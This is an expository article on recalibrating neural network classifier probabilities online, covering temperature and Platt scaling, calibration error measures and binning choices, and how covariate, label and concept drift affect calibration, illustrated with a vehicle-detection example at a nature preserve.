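# Online recalibration of neural network classifiers on data streams, and how well calibration survives distribution drift

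## Classifier probabilities, calibration and drift

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class it can choose between. The classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 70% of the events given a probability of 70% happen. Many networks are poorly calibrated. The usual remedy is recalibration, a small correction to the probabilities that leaves the network unchanged. Practitioners often fit this correction once, on a batch of labelled examples, whereas online recalibration updates it as each new label arrives. The difference matters under drift, which is any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

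One example illustrates most of the ideas. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, imagine a nature preserve whose stewards photograph the grounds to detect illicit vehicles. In place of these photographs they use CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small colour images divided equally among four kinds of vehicle (airplanes, cars, ships and trucks) and six kinds of animal. For each image, a network gives the probability that it shows a vehicle. The label y is 1 for a vehicle and 0 for an animal.

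### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one unrestricted number per class, the logit. A function named the softmax turns the logits z_1, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the sum:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose an image gets a logit of 3 for "vehicle" and 0 for "animal". The exponentials are 20.1 and 1, so the softmax gives a vehicle probability of 20.1/21.1, or 0.95. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which equals the log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)), where f is the network's probability of a vehicle. The outputs have the form of probabilities because they are positive and add up to one, but the softmax does not ensure that 95% of images given a probability of 0.95 show vehicles.

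Networks usually learn by minimising the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the true class. This loss is proper, meaning its expected value is lowest when the reported probability is the true one, so training might be expected to produce calibrated probabilities. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) describe an apparent paradox: the usual corrections for miscalibration minimise the same loss that the network has already minimised.

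*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the classic account of how networks become overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by enlarging the logits. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.999 lowers the loss on an image from 0.05 to 0.001. On new images, some of these near-certain predictions are wrong. Late in the training of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes, the log loss on test images showed overfitting while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks and in those with less regularisation, though they did not claim to have shown causes.

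Overfitting is probably not the only cause of miscalibration. Mattei and Loureiro point to theoretical results on logistic regression in which calibration does not simply worsen as the model gains parameters. Stopping training early can also leave calibration error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the log loss into calibration error and refinement, the remaining loss, which reflects how well the forecasts separate the classes. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the two parts reached their lowest points at different times, so the point of lowest total loss was a compromise between them, with some calibration error left.

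Neural networks can no longer be assumed to be overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three newer image networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes, and found all three underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly with a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. The pattern may depend heavily on how the network was trained. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained a smaller ConvNeXt from scratch on 25 broad ImageNet categories and found it overconfident, with an average confidence of 95.4% but an accuracy of 91.3%. Hekler and colleagues say that they did not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining and regularisation. Recalibration therefore needs labels to determine whether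 to raise or lower a network's confidence.

### The calibration condition

For two classes, a network is calibrated if, for every value p,

P(y = 1 given f = p) = p.

If the classifier is calibrated, 80% of the images that get 0.8 show vehicles. For streams, *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) uses a version of calibration that needs no probability distribution. Over all the steps t at which the forecast f_t was close to p, the average of the labels y_t should also be close to p.

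A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without having any skill. Four in ten CIFAR-10 images show vehicles, so a forecaster that always gives a 0.4 probability of a vehicle is perfectly calibrated on that dataset, but its forecasts don't help distinguish vehicles from other images.

With many classes, the strictest condition applies to the whole list of probabilities: among inputs that get exactly the same list, each class must occur as often as its entry in the list. Data for checking that are rarely sufficient. Most work on neural networks therefore uses top-class calibration, which concerns only the class the network ranks highest. If the network's confidence is the probability it gives to that class, the condition becomes

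P(the top class is correct given confidence = p) = p.

Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, Guo and colleagues expect 80 to be correct.

A network can satisfy top-class calibration while failing the two-class condition. Suppose it gives half the images a vehicle probability of 0.8, and 90% of those show vehicles. It gives the other half 0.2, and 30% of those show vehicles. Its confidence in the top class is always 0.8, and it is right on 90% of the first half and 70% of the second, or 80% overall. It therefore passes the top-class test, even though its vehicle probability is 10 percentage points too low in both halves.

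Both conditions describe an ideal. Guo and colleagues note that no finite sample can verify them exactly, because confidence varies continuously. Researchers therefore estimate a calibration error, an average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency.

### Recalibration and temperature scaling

Recalibration replaces the network's output f with p = m(f), where m is a map with few parameters. Practitioners fit m on labelled examples not used to train the network.

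Temperature scaling is the simplest such map. It divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature, written here as τ because T stands for the length of a stream. For the image with logits 3 and 0, τ = 2 changes the logits to 1.5 and 0 and lowers the probability of a vehicle from 0.95 to 0.82. A probability of 0.73 drops to 0.62, and one of 0.5 doesn't change. Temperatures above 1 move the probabilities towards an even split between the classes, and temperatures below 1 move them towards certainty. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy doesn't either. Mattei and Loureiro show that the method works without access to the logits, because raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the same answer.

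One fits τ by minimising the log loss on the calibration examples. The loss is convex in 1/τ, so a simple search finds the minimum, where the average loss on the examples equals the average loss expected under the corrected probabilities. If the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the loss keeps falling as τ approaches zero, and the fitted correction turns every forecast into a certainty. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard, but this would also prevent the correction of an underconfident network.

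Temperature scaling can reduce calibration error by fitting a single parameter. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible map, with a full matrix of weights and about 10,000 parameters, raised the error to 25.49% because it overfitted the small calibration set. The CIFAR-100 network was overconfident, but temperature scaling also helped ConvNeXt, which was underconfident. In ImageNet tests by Hekler and colleagues, it reduced ConvNeXt's error from 0.094 to 0.016.

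Temperature scaling cannot correct a bias towards one class, because it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. Platt scaling adds a shift to the log-odds to correct this. Franck and colleagues fitted an equivalent two-parameter map to their vehicle-and-animal network, and it multiplied the log-odds by 0.17 and moved them slightly towards "animal". The map reduces a raw score of 0.99 to about 0.66, which shows that the network was overconfident.

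### The stream protocol

On a stream the examples come one at a time, and the correction changes along the way. In the set-up that Gupta and Ramdas use, each step t from 1 to T runs as follows:

1. An input x_t arrives, and the network, whose weights stay fixed, computes f_t.
2. The current correction m_t, which depends only on labels from earlier steps, turns f_t into p_t = m_t(f_t). The system issues p_t.
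3. The true label y_t becomes known.
4. The updating rule takes in the pair (f_t, y_t) and produces the next correction, m_{t+1}.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation*, call this order test-then-train. No forecast uses its own label, so the whole stream can serve as test data. Researchers can compare a correction fitted once, the special case in which m_t is constant, with an updated one on the same stream.

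With τ = 2, the system issues a probability of 0.82 that the image scored at 0.95 shows a vehicle. If the image turns out to show a deer, the log loss is 1.7, and a small step to reduce it raises the temperature. If it shows a truck, the step lowers the temperature, but by less, because the gradient with respect to 1/τ is about four and a half times as large for the deer as for the truck (a ratio of 0.82 to 0.18). Over many such images, the gradients cancel when 82% of the images show vehicles, which is what calibration requires at 0.82. The step size is harder to choose, because large steps overreact to noise and small ones adapt too slowly when the stream changes.

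The third line of the protocol often does not hold in practice. Prati and de Faria point out that confirming a fraudulent card payment may take weeks. The current correction is then based on labels that are weeks old, so it lags any change in the data by at least that long. Other labels never arrive. Lenders learn who repays only among the applicants they accepted, and medical screening has the same gap. If the stewards at the preserve drove out to check only the images that scored above 0.5, they would never get labels for the rest.

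Prati and de Faria propose a stopgap for evaluating a model on unlabelled data, in which each case is counted using the model's own calibrated class probabilities. The bias of this estimate depends on the calibration error of those probabilities, so the estimate is least reliable when calibration has worsened, which is when an operator most needs it.

### Three kinds of drift

The calibration condition involves the joint distribution of inputs and labels as well as the network. Change the distribution, and a calibrated network can lose its calibration without a single weight having moved. Three kinds of change come up throughout the literature:

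| Kind | What changes | What stays fixed | At the preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | The inputs, P(x) | The label probabilities for each input, P(y given x) | Winter brings more photographs taken at dusk |
| Label drift | The class frequencies, P(y) | The inputs within each class, P(x given y) | A road closes, and vehicles fall from 40% to 10% of images |
| Concept drift | The label probabilities for each input, P(y given x) | Nothing need stay fixed | The stewards start to count horse-drawn carts as vehicles |

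*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, as does much of the field. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) lists the same three kinds of drift as the table but requires P(x) to stay fixed under concept drift. Webb and colleagues apply that restriction only to the "pure" form of concept drift. The kinds also overlap, because label drift usually changes P(y given x) as well. When the road closes, for example, a blurry shape in the trees becomes less likely to be a truck.

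Label drift is still worth distinguishing because its effect on a calibrated network follows exactly from Bayes' rule. The odds that an image shows a vehicle, given its score, are the prior odds (those before seeing the image) times a factor that depends only on how often each class produces that score. Label drift changes the prior odds but not this factor. When vehicles fall from 40% to 10% of images, the prior odds fall sixfold, from 0.4/0.6 to 0.1/0.9. An image scored 0.8 used to have odds of 4 to 1; its odds are now 2 to 3, so the true probability is 0.4. The true log-odds shift by the same amount at every score, so a correction that includes a shift can fully restore calibration, but a temperature alone cannot.

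Covariate drift would not harm calibration if the network had learned the true probability for every image, but real networks are calibrated only on average over a mix of images. Suppose half the images that a network scores at 0.8 are daylight shots, of which 90% show vehicles, and half are dusk shots, of which 70% do. The average is 80%. If dusk shots grow to nine-tenths of the group, the average falls to 72%, even though the probability of a vehicle given any particular image has not changed. An updated correction can map 0.8 to 0.72, but it cannot recover the separate rates of 90% and 70% because both kinds of image have the same score.

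New subtypes are a harsher form of drift. Su and colleagues give the example of a network that learns vehicles from airplanes and cars, and animals from birds and cats, and then meets a ship and a deer. It labels both as vehicles, with equal confidence. The deer was always an animal, so the rule linking images to labels hasn't changed, and in that respect the case resembles covariate drift. But Su and colleagues think it fits the standard categories poorly, because the change is in what the picture shows, not in the image quality.

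With concept drift, the same picture gets a different label. Suppose a tenth of the images that score 0.2 show horse-drawn carts, and the stewards change their rule so that carts count as vehicles instead of animals. Vehicles then make up 30% of the images with that score, up from 20%. The images look the same as before, which is why detecting such a change typically requires labelled data, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). Raising the forecast from 0.2 to 0.3 restores calibration, but it also raises the forecast for every deer with the same score.

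The speed of a drift matters as well as its kind. Webb and colleagues measure the size of a drift separately from its duration and rate. A road closure takes effect overnight, and all earlier labels bias the correction until enough new ones have come in. The share of dusk photographs rises gradually over months, so last week's labels are still nearly representative.

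## Measuring calibration on a stream

A single forecast cannot show whether a classifier is calibrated, so measures of calibration compare groups of forecasts with the labels that followed. On a stream, the analyst has to choose how to group forecasts by value and by time, and either choice can hide miscalibration.

### The basic measures

Suppose the system issues only a limited set of values, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on. For each value v, let n_v be the number of steps at which p_t = v, and let ȳ_v be the share of those steps at which the event happened. The calibration error, K1, is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency:

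K1 = Σ_v (n_v / T) · |v − ȳ_v|

Its root-mean-square form, K2, gives more weight to large gaps:

K2 = √( Σ_v (n_v / T) · (v − ȳ_v)² )

Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) note in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* that K2² ≤ K1 ≤ K2 on every stream. Some papers report K2², which makes errors look small. If every forecast is off by 0.05, K1 is 0.05 but K2² is 0.0025.

The signed bias needs no grouping. It is the average forecast minus the average label:

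Signed bias = (1/T) · Σ_t (p_t − y_t)

A positive signed bias means the forecasts are too high on average. K1 does not show the direction of the error, but the signed bias can be zero when errors at different forecast values cancel.

The two usual proper losses score each forecast against its own label:

Brier score = (1/T) · Σ_t (p_t − y_t)²

Log loss = −(1/T) · Σ_t [ y_t log p_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − p_t) ]

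The Brier score and the log loss differ most on confident mistakes. If the system gives an event a probability of 0.001 and the event happens, that step adds 0.998 to the Brier sum and 6.9 to the log loss sum. The log loss is infinite if the system gives a probability of zero to an event that happens. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, which covers 82 measures, Lane (2025) warns that a few mislabelled examples can therefore distort the log loss badly.

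Sharpness describes how well the forecasts separate events from non-events. Gupta and Ramdas define it as

Sharpness = Σ_v (n_v / T) · ȳ_v²

It is lowest when all the forecasts fall in one group and highest when every group contains only events or only non-events.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate outcomes, and a short calculation pulls them apart. Take the steps with forecast v. A share ȳ_v of them are events, each with a squared error of (1 − v)², and the rest have a squared error of v². Their average is

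ȳ_v (1 − v)² + (1 − ȳ_v) v² = (v − ȳ_v)² + ȳ_v (1 − ȳ_v).

Averaging over all values of v, weighted by n_v / T, gives

Brier score = K2² + refinement, where refinement = Σ_v (n_v / T) · ȳ_v (1 − ȳ_v).

Refinement also equals the overall event rate minus sharpness, so on a given set of labels, sharper forecasts always have lower refinement.

Suppose a system issues 100 forecasts of 0.9, followed by 80 events, and 100 forecasts of 0.3, followed by 30 events:

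| Forecast | Observed rate | Gap | Squared gap | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.185 | 0.19 |

K1 is 0.05 and K2² is 0.005. The Brier score of 0.19 is the sum of K2² and the refinement, 0.185. The signed bias is also 0.05, because the average forecast is 0.6 and the event rate is 0.55. Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 would lower the Brier score to 0.185. No choice of the two values could lower it further, because refinement is the lowest Brier score possible using only each case's group. An online method has to approach that score without knowing the observed rates in advance.

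In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) trace this split to work published between 1963 and 1983 and prove a version of it for every proper loss. In *Calibeating Made Simple*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that for the log loss, the refinement part is the average entropy within the groups, a measure of how unpredictable the labels remain. The calibration part is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from forecasting v when the observed rate is ȳ_v. In the example, the log loss of 0.578 splits into 0.556 of refinement and 0.022 of calibration error.

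The split is informative only if forecasts repeat. Neural networks rarely output exactly the same number twice, and when every forecast is different, each group contains one case. Refinement is then zero and K2² equals the whole Brier score, however good the forecasts are. Analysts therefore have to round or bin the forecasts.

### Calibration without skill

Now suppose another system forecasts 0.55 for all 200 cases. Since 110 of them are events, K1, K2 and the signed bias are all zero, so someone who chose between the two systems by K1 alone would pick the constant forecast. But a constant forecast has no skill. Its Brier score is 0.2475, compared with 0.19 for the miscalibrated system, and its log loss is 0.688, compared with 0.578.

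A forecaster who reports the exact probabilities can have a higher calibration error than one who always gives the same forecast. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each probability exactly never repeats a value, so the unbinned K1 is at least 1/3. If the forecaster always says 0.5 instead, the error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Binning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that, on every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing all forecasts with their average never increases the error, whatever the labels are.

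A calibration measure should therefore always be reported with a proper loss. If a correction lowers K1 but raises the Brier score, it has worsened refinement more than it has improved calibration.

### How averaging over time hides drift

Suppose a system forecasts 0.75 at every step. Events happen 90% of the time in the first half of the stream and 60% in the second, so the overall rate is 75% and the final K1 is zero. Yet the forecast was 0.15 too low throughout the first half and 0.15 too high throughout the second.

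| Steps seen | Event rate so far | Cumulative K1 | K1 in the latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| T/4 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| T/2 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3T/4 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| T | 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 |

After the drift, the new errors cancelled the old ones, so the system would appear to recover on a graph of cumulative K1.

The Brier score still includes these errors, but the usual split, which groups by forecast alone, counts them as refinement instead of calibration error. The score over the whole stream is 0.1875, and this split assigns all of it to refinement. Foster and Hart's version also allows finer groups, such as by forecast and half of the stream. With those groups, the 0.1875 splits into a squared calibration error of 0.0225 and a refinement of 0.165. A correction that changed the forecast to 0.9 for the first half and 0.6 for the second could have removed the 0.0225.

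There are three common ways to report a measure over time:

- **Cumulative:** all steps from 1 to t. It has the least sampling noise, and it is the quantity that most theoretical guarantees concern, but errors in opposite directions can cancel.
- **Windowed:** the latest W steps, recomputed as the stream moves on. It follows recent conditions, but still mixes old and new data just after a change.
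- **Per-period:** separate blocks, such as months. Errors in different blocks cannot cancel, but a change in the middle of a block can still disappear in the average.

In the example, when a sliding window is half before the change and half after it, 75% of its contents are events, so its K1 is briefly zero. Plotting the signed bias makes this zero easier to interpret, because the bias moves from −0.15 through zero to +0.15.

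Shorter windows mix less old data with new but increase the noise. Suppose the true event rate matches the forecast of 0.75. The observed rate will differ from the forecast by about 0.07 on average with 25 labels, and by less than 0.02 with 400. So even without drift, the average of the per-period errors will usually be larger than the cumulative error. Lane describes ways to judge this noise by simulation, such as drawing artificial labels from the forecast probabilities, which makes the forecaster calibrated by construction, and measuring how large K1 becomes. Repeating such a check at every step also raises the chance of a false alarm, so monitoring needs sequential tests.

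The Brier score can change even when the calibration gap does not. In the example, it rises from 0.1125 in the first half to 0.2625 in the second, while the gap stays at 0.15. The rise comes entirely from refinement, since events with a 60% chance are harder to predict than events with a 90% chance. Proper losses such as the Brier score are therefore more useful for comparing two corrections over the same period than for comparing one correction across periods.

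Published experiments often report only cumulative error. Hu and colleagues built a stream of 200,000 cat and dog images in which each label had a 20% chance of being flipped after the midpoint, and reported results for the whole stream. A group of images with a 90% event rate before the midpoint would have a 74% rate afterwards. A constant forecast of 0.82 for that group would have no cumulative error, despite being off by 0.08 in both halves. Low error over the whole stream therefore does not show that a method adapted to the change. Gupta and Ramdas examined separate windows of 500 steps in some of their synthetic streams. They also calculated the error from the known label probabilities, which removes label noise but is impossible with real data.

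When labels arrive late, each case should count towards the period when the system made the forecast. Otherwise a calibration failure in March may appear in the figures for April.

### Choosing the bins

With bins, K1 compares the average forecast in each bin with the event rate for those forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas use ten bins of width 0.1 in their main experiments. Errors can cancel within wide bins. Suppose half the forecasts in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 are 0.72, with an event rate of 0.82, and half are 0.78, with an event rate of 0.68. The average forecast and the average event rate are both 0.75, so the bin shows no error, although every forecast in it is off by 0.10.

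Narrow bins have the opposite problem. With ten bins and 200 labels, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1 will have a K1 of about 0.07 on average, from chance alone. With 2,000 labels it will be about 0.02. A short window will therefore tend to look worse than a long one even if nothing has changed.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a best number of bins on the order of the cube root of the sample size. The remaining bias shrinks in inverse proportion to that cube root, so halving it takes about eight times as many labels. Lane cites a test on 5,000 examples in which cross-validation selected 14 bins, within the range of 10 to 20 that researchers usually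 choose by habit.

Detecting a calibration error can require different bins from estimating its size. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) studies this for models that predict a continuous quantity, not for classifiers. In one example with 5,000 samples, the errors alternate between positive and negative 50 times across the scale. A few wide bins would miss them, but in theory a test can use up to 303 bins before noise pushes the combined risk of a false alarm or a missed error above 10%. For an error of a given size, this limit grows with the square of the sample size, so halving the window would cut the limit to a quarter.

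Bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of forecasts. Lane reports that bins with equal numbers give less bias. On a stream, however, bin edges computed from the current window move whenever the forecasts drift, and this alone can change K1. Fixing the edges using data from an earlier period makes windows easier to compare, but some bins may become nearly empty.

No choice of bins removes the jumps at their edges. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose a classifier forecasts the probability that an image shows a truck. Half the images show deer and get 0.499, and half show trucks and get 0.501. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin, and the error is zero. With an even number, an edge at 0.5 separates them, and the error is 0.499. Changing every forecast by 0.001 would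 make the classifier perfectly calibrated, so the larger figure is a misleading measure of how far the forecasts are from calibration.

### Top-class and per-class error

With more than two classes, analysts usually compute K1 for the top class only, and errors on different classes can then cancel. Suppose trucks become rarer on a stream and ships more common. Truck forecasts will tend to be too high and ship forecasts too low, so a group that contains both may show no gap.

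The per-class error avoids this by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question, computing K1 for each and averaging the results. It works less well with a hundred classes, because most of the probabilities are then close to zero. If a class gets a forecast of 0.001 but occurs 1% of the time, the gap is only 0.009, although the forecast is ten times too low. Lane describes variants that leave out very small probabilities. This stops them from diluting the average but also leaves out mistakes like this one.

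A correction designed for two classes can be applied to the top class's probability when there are more than two. In a test with 100 classes, Hu and colleagues corrected the highest probability and rescaled the other 99 so that the total remained one. If the correction lowers the top probability far enough, another class becomes the prediction, so the procedure can change accuracy as well as calibration. Their two-class guarantees do not strictly apply to this procedure.

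### Measures without bins

The smooth calibration error avoids sudden jumps by limiting how finely it can separate nearby forecasts. It is the largest value of

(1/T) · Σ_t w(p_t) · (y_t − p_t)

over all weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and change by no more than the difference between two forecasts. Without the limit on how fast w changes, the maximum is K1 itself, as *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) notes. The best weight would then be +1 wherever events are more common than forecast and −1 wherever they are less common. In the example with deer and trucks, that weight has to jump from −1 to +1 between 0.499 and 0.501. The smooth version allows a change of only 0.002, and the error falls from 0.499 to about 0.0005.

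*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) defines the distance to calibration as the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. For the deer and trucks, this distance is at most 0.001, because moving every forecast to 0.5 would make them perfectly calibrated. The distance is hard to compute in general, but *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes it exactly for a recorded stream of T steps. The algorithm is too slow for long streams because its running time grows with the fourth power of T.

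The smooth calibration error is a practical but loose substitute for the distance from calibration. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives a lower bound of s and an upper bound of 4√(2s) on this distance, where s is the smooth error. If s is 0.02, the distance could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.8. Forecasts and labels alone do not determine the distance, so a better formula cannot close this gap. According to *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026), the smooth error is essentially the best approximation available, up to constant factors.

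Hartline and colleagues propose the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), which is simpler to compute. It divides the forecasts at a boundary q, adds up the errors on each side and squares the two sums:

ATB = average over q from 0 to 1 of [ (Σ_{p_t < q} (p_t − y_t))² + (Σ_{p_t ≥ q} (p_t − y_t))² ] / T²

Computing ATB takes little longer than sorting the forecasts. On a batch of independent labels, the expected ATB is lowest for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, because chance variation in the labels adds the same amount to the expected score whatever the forecasts are, and only real errors can raise it further. The proof does not carry over directly to online recalibration, where each forecast depends on earlier labels. A constant forecast at the true base rate also has an ATB close to zero on a large sample, so ATB should still be reported with a proper loss.

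*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a classifier that predicts labels from the forecasts, which also works with many classes. To estimate K1, the classifier only has to be right about whether events are more or less common than forecast at each forecast value. Where it gets the direction wrong, the estimate is biased in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the actual frequency. Drift makes this a risk, because a classifier fitted before a change may have the wrong direction afterwards, when the gap is large.

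### Matching the measure to the decision

Suppose the stewards at the nature preserve gain 1 from catching a vehicle and each trip costs 0.85, so a trip is worthwhile when the probability of a vehicle is above 0.85. In the earlier example, they would drive out for every image scored at 0.9, expecting to gain 0.05 per trip, but they would lose 0.05 per trip on average because only 80% of those images show vehicles. If a trip cost 0.5, the same calibration error would not reduce their payoff, since going would be the right choice at 80% as well as at 90%. For one fixed decision, the relevant measure is therefore the payoff lost by taking the forecasts at face value. Foster and Hart show that this loss is the calibration part of a proper loss defined by the decision maker's payoffs.

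A provider who does not know how people will use the forecasts needs a guarantee that covers every use. Gopalan and Hu describe the calibration decision loss, the largest average loss for any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It is at least K2² and at most twice K1. A K1 of 0.05 therefore means that no such user loses more than 0.10 per decision on average, but the actual loss may be far smaller. If every forecast is 0.5 and the event rate is 55%, someone who has to guess the outcome can lose the full 0.10. If the forecasts are spread evenly across the scale and each is 0.05 too high, the worst loss is only about 0.003, because few forecasts lie close enough to any one threshold to change a decision. Like K1, the decision loss can jump after tiny changes and needs many samples to estimate.

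Planning often depends on totals. If the stewards schedule patrols by the expected number of vehicles, they need the signed bias for each planning period. With the constant forecast of 0.75, they would expect 15 too few vehicles per 100 images before the drift and 15 too many after it, even though the expected and actual totals would match over the whole stream.

The Brier score and log loss are better than K1 for choosing between two corrections over the same steps, because they also count any loss of refinement. On real data, they can favour a different correction from the one K1 favours. Log loss suits uses in which a near-certain forecast that fails does serious harm, while the Brier score is safer when some labels are wrong. If a system acts automatically on its top class and sends uncertain cases to a person, the top-class calibration error in recent windows is the natural check on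 the confidence threshold. When mistakes on some classes are much more serious than on others, as in medical diagnosis, the calibration error for each of those classes should be reported separately.

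## Corrections that are updated after each label

An online correction consists of a family of maps from the network's probability to a corrected one, and a rule that updates the choice of map after each label. The family limits which errors the correction can remove, no matter how many labels arrive, while the rule determines how quickly the correction follows a change in the data.

### The Platt map

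Platt scaling stretches and shifts the log-odds:

p = sigmoid(a · logit f + b)

Here logit f is the log-odds of f, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability. In terms of odds, the same map is

p/(1 − p) = e^b · (f/(1 − f))^a.

A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Setting a to 0.5 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. Setting b to −1 instead multiplies the original odds by 0.37, which gives a probability of 0.60. A slope a between 0 and 1 corrects overconfidence, and a slope above 1 corrects underconfidence. A positive shift b raises all forecasts, and a negative one lowers them. With a = 1 and b = 0, the forecasts don't change. A negative slope reverses the order of the forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas note that this can make sense if drift has made the network's predictions the opposite of reality. For two classes, temperature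 scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/τ, as *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) points out.

The same family has other names. The statistician David Cox proposed the map

p = e^α f^β / (e^α f^β + (1 − f)^β)

in 1958. Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − f)^β gives odds of e^α · (f/(1 − f))^β, so Cox's β is the Platt slope a and Cox's α is the shift b. The linear log-odds map that Franck and colleagues use has a scale γ and a multiplier δ in place of β and e^α, so a = γ and b = log δ. For the vehicle network, whose log-odds they multiplied by 0.17, they fitted δ = 0.89, so b = −0.12. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) shows that a common way of making combined forecasts more extreme is also Platt scaling, applied to the geometric mean of the forecasts.

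Cox used the one-parameter version to test calibration rather than correct it. According to Mattei and Loureiro, this seems to have been the first use of temperature scaling, and medical researchers still use variants of the test. A fitted β of 1 is consistent with calibration, while a value between 0 and 1 means the probabilities "vary too much".

Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, notes that some authors use the name "Platt scaling" for sigmoid(a·f + b), which takes the probability f as input instead of its log-odds. No choice of a and b makes this version return every f unchanged, so it would distort the probabilities of a network that was already calibrated.

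### What the map can repair

Label drift shifts the true log-odds by the same amount at every score, as Bayes' rule showed earlier, so a Platt map can correct it exactly. If the share of vehicles changes from r to r′, a calibrated network needs the correction

logit p = logit f + log[ r′/(1 − r′) ] − log[ r/(1 − r) ].

This is a Platt map with a = 1. If vehicles fall from half the images to a fifth, the prior odds fall from 1 to 0.25, so b = log 0.25 = −1.39. A score of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 1, so the corrected probability is 0.5. A score of 0.95 becomes 0.83, and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the network already needed a Platt correction before the drift, only the shift changes, by −1.39, and the slope stays the same.

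Someone who knows the new class frequencies can apply this formula without waiting for labels. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2019) proves that its methods for matching the average forecast to the class frequencies reduce the loss if the frequencies are known exactly. Other methods estimate the frequencies from unlabelled inputs. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) does so on a stream, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also assumes that the inputs within each class have not changed.

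That assumption matters because the class frequencies do not show which kind of drift occurred. Suppose vehicles become rarer because the camera now takes more photographs of open grass, while 80% of the images scored at 0.8 still show vehicles. Applying the label-drift formula would then lower a correct forecast of 0.8 to 0.5. Tasche notes more generally that many different maps can match a given class frequency. A map fitted to labels avoids this mistake because it uses the event rate at each score, but it cannot be fitted until those labels arrive.

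Even without drift, a Platt map may have the wrong shape. If the network's logits are normally distributed with the same variance in each class, the true log-odds are linear in the logit, so a Platt map fits them exactly. If the variances differ, the true log-odds also contain a squared term, which the map cannot reproduce. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) gives an example in which Platt scaling stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data. However, *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) gives conditions under which Platt scaling of a linear classifier becomes calibrated as the calibration set grows.

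Concept drift can cause miscalibration that no strictly increasing map can correct. Suppose a network gives a third of the images a score of 0.2, a third 0.5 and a third 0.8. After the drift, vehicles make up 60%, 20% and 70% of these groups. Calibrated forecasts would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7, but a strictly increasing map must give the group scored 0.5 a higher forecast than the group scored 0.2. The Platt map with the lowest log loss has a = 0.145 and b = 0. Its forecasts are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which reduce the calibration error only from 0.27 to 0.20.

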